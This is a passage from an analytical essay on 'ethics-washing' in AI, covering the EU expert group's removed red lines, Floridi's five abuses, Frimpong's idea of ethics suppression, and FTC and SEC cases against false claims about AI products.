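Wagner's larger claim, that ethics takes the place of law, is harder to establish. It would need evidence that lawmakers held back because voluntary principles existed. The EU's experience counts against the strongest version of the claim. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after publishing its guidelines, and the Act made several of their requirements binding. Ethics may still have delayed the law or shaped it in industry's favour.

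Delacroix and Wagner make the accusation about motives more directly, writing that the purpose of companies' ethics boards is political and that a board succeeds if it prevents regulation or narrows its scope. But they also mention that Facebook and Microsoft had publicly asked for more regulation. Those requests complicate the claim that companies simply want to avoid regulation, although a company can support regulation in general and oppose the clauses that would cost it money.

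### Metzinger and the missing red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, belonged to the 52-member group that wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports his definition of ethics-washing: companies engage in an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation, and the longer the debate lasts, the longer their business model is safe.

According to Metzinger, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text contained neither that term nor "non-negotiable".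 In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) had already said that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

Companies supplied 23 of the 52 members, or 26 counting their lobbying associations, and four members were ethics experts. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said the head of the trade association DigitalEurope had made sure the term disappeared. The head of DigitalEurope declined to comment.

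The evidence that industry members removed the red lines is fairly good, since two people who were present said so. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agrees with Metzinger but had helped him prepare text for the guidelines, so he isn't an independent witness. The group also interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines in time. The delay helped companies that didn't want binding rules, but it doesn't prove they planned it.

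At least one deletion followed pressure from academics rather than industry. A section on long-term risks, including AI systems that might become independent or conscious, was removed after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines "lukewarm" and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject.

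Several of the red lines later became law. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires providers to ensure people know when they are talking to a machine. It has exceptions and doesn't cover military systems. If industry members wanted to keep binding limits out of Europe, they largely failed on these points. They may instead have wanted to delay the limits, and five years did pass between the guidelines and the Act, but EU laws of this size normally take years.

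### Floridi's five abuses

Luciano Floridi disagreed with Metzinger inside the expert group but shared his worry that companies would misuse ethics. Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) distinguishes five abuses. The table lists his definitions and the evidence each would require.

| Abuse | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics shopping | Choosing principles from those on offer to justify existing behaviour | The company picked principles to match its practices and then revised none of the practices |
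| Ethics bluewashing | Making misleading claims or superficial gestures in order to look more ethical | A public claim that the company's records or products contradict |
| Ethics lobbying | Using ethics to delay, replace or weaken good legislation | Lobbying records, and a law that arrived later or weaker because of them |
| Ethics dumping | Doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and importing the results | Records of where the company developed a system and whose data it used |
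| Ethics shirking | Doing less ethical work where the company expects less return from it | Different treatment of similar people in different places |

The last two go beyond published principles. A company could develop facial recognition using data from people in a country with weak privacy law, then sell it in the EU, without making any false statement about its ethics.

Floridi considered the EU guidelines a remedy for ethics shopping, because anyone in Europe could adopt them instead of writing their own. To counter bluewashing, he recommended measuring how trustworthy AI products are and certifying them. But a customer can mistake a genuine ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof that a product is fair.

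### Measuring the gap between words and conduct

Gaps between companies' ethics codes and their conduct existed before AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a review by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1,000 largest American companies as listed in 1994. Most had adopted the inexpensive parts of an ethics programme, such as a written code, but they varied widely in how far they put it into practice. The researchers concluded that the programmes depended heavily on support from other systems and informal habits inside the company.

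Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found that AI and data companies differ considerably in how they use ethics. An accusation of ethics-washing against the whole industry is therefore weaker than one against a specific company over a specific commitment.

Counting words doesn't provide that evidence. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Seven of 52 research articles OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text.

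Wilfley and colleagues discuss these results in connection with ethics-washing, but they compared only language and didn't examine what OpenAI built or released. A company that seldom mentions ethics also makes few ethical claims, at least under that name. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI mostly describes its responsibilities as safety and risk, which fit tests and thresholds more easily than questions of justice do.

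### Bietti's warning and the case for ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the language of ethics to support deregulation, but she objects to the reaction, which she calls ethics bashing. Critics come to equate ethics with ethics boards and voluntary codes, and then dismiss moral philosophy as public relations or a distraction from politics. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to investigate which policies are better.

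Critics of AI principles need ethical inquiry themselves, for example to argue about how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Bietti's reply defends ethics as a discipline but does not support any particular company's ethics board.

Green (2021) agrees with the critics that business has often taken up ethics superficially. He argues that since almost nobody opposes being ethical, the central dispute is over what "ethics" involves and who gets to define it. On this view, whoever decides what a principle means for a compliance form is exercising power.

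Delacroix and Wagner argue that ethics and regulation need not compete. They think ethics should be the law's "critical best friend", used to question rules that work badly and suggest what new ones should cover. Their model is British healthcare, where professional ethics and regulation have developed together. They also distinguish companies' strategic self-regulation from established arrangements, such as the boards that review university research. AI mostly lacks the institutions this reply depends on, as Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine showed, so Delacroix and Wagner want professional bodies for people who work with data.

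Harcourt warns the critics against "us-washing", his term for the habit of blaming AI so that people can feel innocent. He describes a label on a cash register that told staff to smile when they gave change, and he thinks a society that gives such orders shouldn't be surprised by chatbots that pretend to commiserate. The point applies to employers who want to rank thousands of applicants cheaply, since they create the demand for the software. It doesn't excuse a supplier that makes false claims about fairness, nor does Harcourt suggest it does.

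### Whether there is a gap to bridge

Accusations of ethics-washing usually assume a gap between principles and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025) question this assumption in *The Gaps that Never Were*, arguing that talk of gaps and bridges implies that principles and practices are separate and unchanging, and that work moves in a straight line from one to the other. In fieldwork with three start-ups that were revising both their principles and their practices, they found that the two were intertwined and that values shifted over time and with circumstances.

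One organisation in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's 2026 interviews built a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation. Its designers cared about users' safety from the beginning, but a general principle of safety was not enough to determine the design. They had to work out what safety meant by imagining someone using the chatbot while an abuser looked over their shoulder. They therefore required no account, added a button for leaving quickly, and made each session reset after two hours of inactivity.

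Ruster and Davis's description probably fits small organisations best, because the people who discuss the principles there are often close to the product. Their evidence comes from three start-ups that were already working on their principles, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. A large company that publishes five fixed principles has itself separated the text from its conduct, and readers can reasonably compare the two.

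Their account lets principles change as the work goes on, so a company could adjust them to fit whatever it already does, which Floridi calls ethics shopping. One way to tell learning from shopping is to check whether the revised principle ever made the company's work harder. In the chatbot's case it did, because collecting less information made help harder to personalise or continue later.

### Imperfect routines as a foothold

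A weak compliance routine can still help employees who want their company to do more. The data scientist who added fairness questions to a privacy form gained allies by doing so, and New York's auditors used a narrow law to start conversations with employers who had never discussed responsible AI.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews suggest that a formal mandate matters a great deal. A researcher who handled data about trafficking victims at an international organisation refused to share case information with law enforcement. The researcher's unit was on the organisation's protection side, so the refusal was part of the job. Another participant, who was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour, concluded that it required long contact with the people who would use it. The fellowship that paid for the work provided no resources, connections or mandate for this. The developer lost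 motivation, and the prototype remained unfinished.

Both people had ethical convictions, so their different circumstances could plausibly explain the different results. But the study rests on 14 interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers found six participants through professional connections and five through referrals, and they didn't observe anyone at work or interview survivors. Because people in this field share a moral purpose, commercial motives explain less fully why a concern gets lost.

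A foothold can also disappear. One interviewee described tools that nobody continued after the staff responsible for them had left.

### Ethics suppression

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, offers another alternative to the accusation of ethics-washing. Frimpong defines ethics suppression as ethical oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions, because authority, time or priorities have shifted against it. The company may be sincere and have real reviewers, but competition shortens the time they get, managers put the launch first, and responsibility is so widely divided that nobody can stop a release.

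This is close to decoupling, the older term for a gap between formal policies and practice. Frimpong adds that competitive pressure is a cause, and that oversight can lose influence over time without any change to the organisation chart.

Frimpong's study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, including company policies, executives' statements and journalism. It sorts the evidence under five headings, such as competitive pressure and whether staff could escalate concerns. The Google case relies on the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and the OpenAI case on the resignations of safety researchers and the leadership crisis of 2023. Frimpong concludes that all four companies had ethics structures with much less authority than their visibility implied.

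The design can't establish that competition caused this. Frimpong chose companies partly because they had documented controversies, and all four face strong competition, so the study can't compare them with a company under less pressure. One person coded the documents, and nobody was interviewed. The Microsoft case is especially weak. Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict there but still uses the company to illustrate that mature governance doesn't remove the risk, so it is hard to see what finding would have counted against the theory.

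Frimpong recommends that regulators ask whether reviewers can delay a release, whom they report to, and whether they have a guaranteed minimum time for review. These are still good practical questions, because an inspector could verify the answers but not a company's sincerity.

### Three explanations that look alike from outside

Suppose a company publishes a commitment to fairness, and a year later the only trace of it in the company's procedures is one question on the privacy form: "Have you considered bias?" This could have happened in at least three ways.

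Managers may have wanted good publicity and chosen a question because it would change nothing. Ethics-washing usually means this kind of deliberate show.

Alternatively, an employee may have asked for a test with a limit and the authority to stop a launch, and got only the question. In that case the narrowing is honest and done by someone with little power. The workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the "ethics entrepreneurs" of its title, were often in this position, and Frimpong's ethics suppression also largely fits this description.

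Alternatively, everyone, including the managers, may have wanted to act, but the privacy form deals with personal data and has no place for comparing groups. In that case, the concern doesn't fit the category, however powerful or sincere the people using it are.

| Evidence | Deliberate show | Narrowing by people with little power | Category that can't hold the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and messages from when staff wrote the question | Managers ask for something that won't affect launches | Staff propose a stronger test, and managers refuse it | Nobody raises the missing concern, or people say it belongs to another department |
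| Staff gain time and authority | Managers prevent them from using it | The test becomes stronger | Staff answer the same question more thoroughly |
| Other companies use the same form | Results depend on managers' motives | Results depend on the standing of the staff | The same concern is missing nearly everywhere |
| A public scandal over bias | The company changes its statements but not its product | Staff push through changes they had already prepared | Staff have to invent a new procedure |

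Some of the cases fit one column quite well. The data scientist whose company repeatedly turned down bias checklists is an example of someone with little power. The medical device standard ISO 14971 leaves out unfairness that injures nobody, whichever manufacturer uses it, which points to the category as the cause. Deliberate show is the hardest to document, because the best evidence is in internal messages that outsiders see only after a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator's demand.

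The explanations can also combine. A manager who wants little to change may choose the privacy form because its questions are narrow, and the omission will then look like an innocent result of using the form. The company's response when someone points out the omission is therefore good evidence of its intent. If it learns that the form can't detect unequal results and keeps relying on it when it could afford a better test, it can no longer blame a bad category.

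Do-Ngoc and Carmel found another possibility, that each person in a chain leaves the concern to the next. One developer thought ethical questions belonged to whoever applied the technology. An investigator described several layers of validation and left the final judgement to the courts. Both were sincere and could see the concern.

These problems need different remedies. Penalties may deter a deliberate show of ethics, but they do little for an employee who lacks authority and needs a veto or a protected deadline. Ethics training won't help in either case, although it might help people who haven't noticed a concern. Fixing a category that is too narrow requires a new form, or a change to the law or standard behind it.

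### Published principles as public claims

Motive is less of an obstacle in American consumer law, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deception without proving that it intended to mislead anyone. The Commission has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Of Floridi's five abuses, bluewashing is the closest to what this law prohibits.

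In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts after promising to delete them. To settle these deception claims, Everalbum had to delete those photos and also the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

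A case from December 2024 comes closer to AI principles. IntelliVision sold facial recognition software that it claimed was free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, while claiming to have used millions of faces. In New York, a hiring software vendor had made a similar claim about its bias audit. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, but a false claim that software is unbiased can still be deceptive.

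These actions continued after the change of administration in 2025. That April the FTC took action against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed it used its clients' data in machine learning to choose investments, which the SEC found it hadn't done. The two firms paid $400,000 in total without admitting or denying the findings. Investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule have a harder task than the SEC had in these cases, because they must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it.

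All these cases concerned statements of fact about a product or service. A general commitment to fairness is much harder to enforce. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The court held that the code expressed aspirations, which cannot be false.

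This gives companies a reason to keep their principles vague. It also means that a compliance routine can give a principle legal force it lacked. A company that says "we value fairness" is stating an aspiration, but if it says "we test every model for differences between groups before release," it is making a factual claim, and the routine creates records that could prove the claim false. Anthropic's threshold for AI research gained some of this force when the company mentioned it in a filing for investors.

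The protection still covers only the truth of what a company says. The order against IntelliVision bars the company from misrepresenting how accurately its software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and requires reliable testing to support any claim that the software is unbiased. IntelliVision can comply by testing the software or by dropping the claim.
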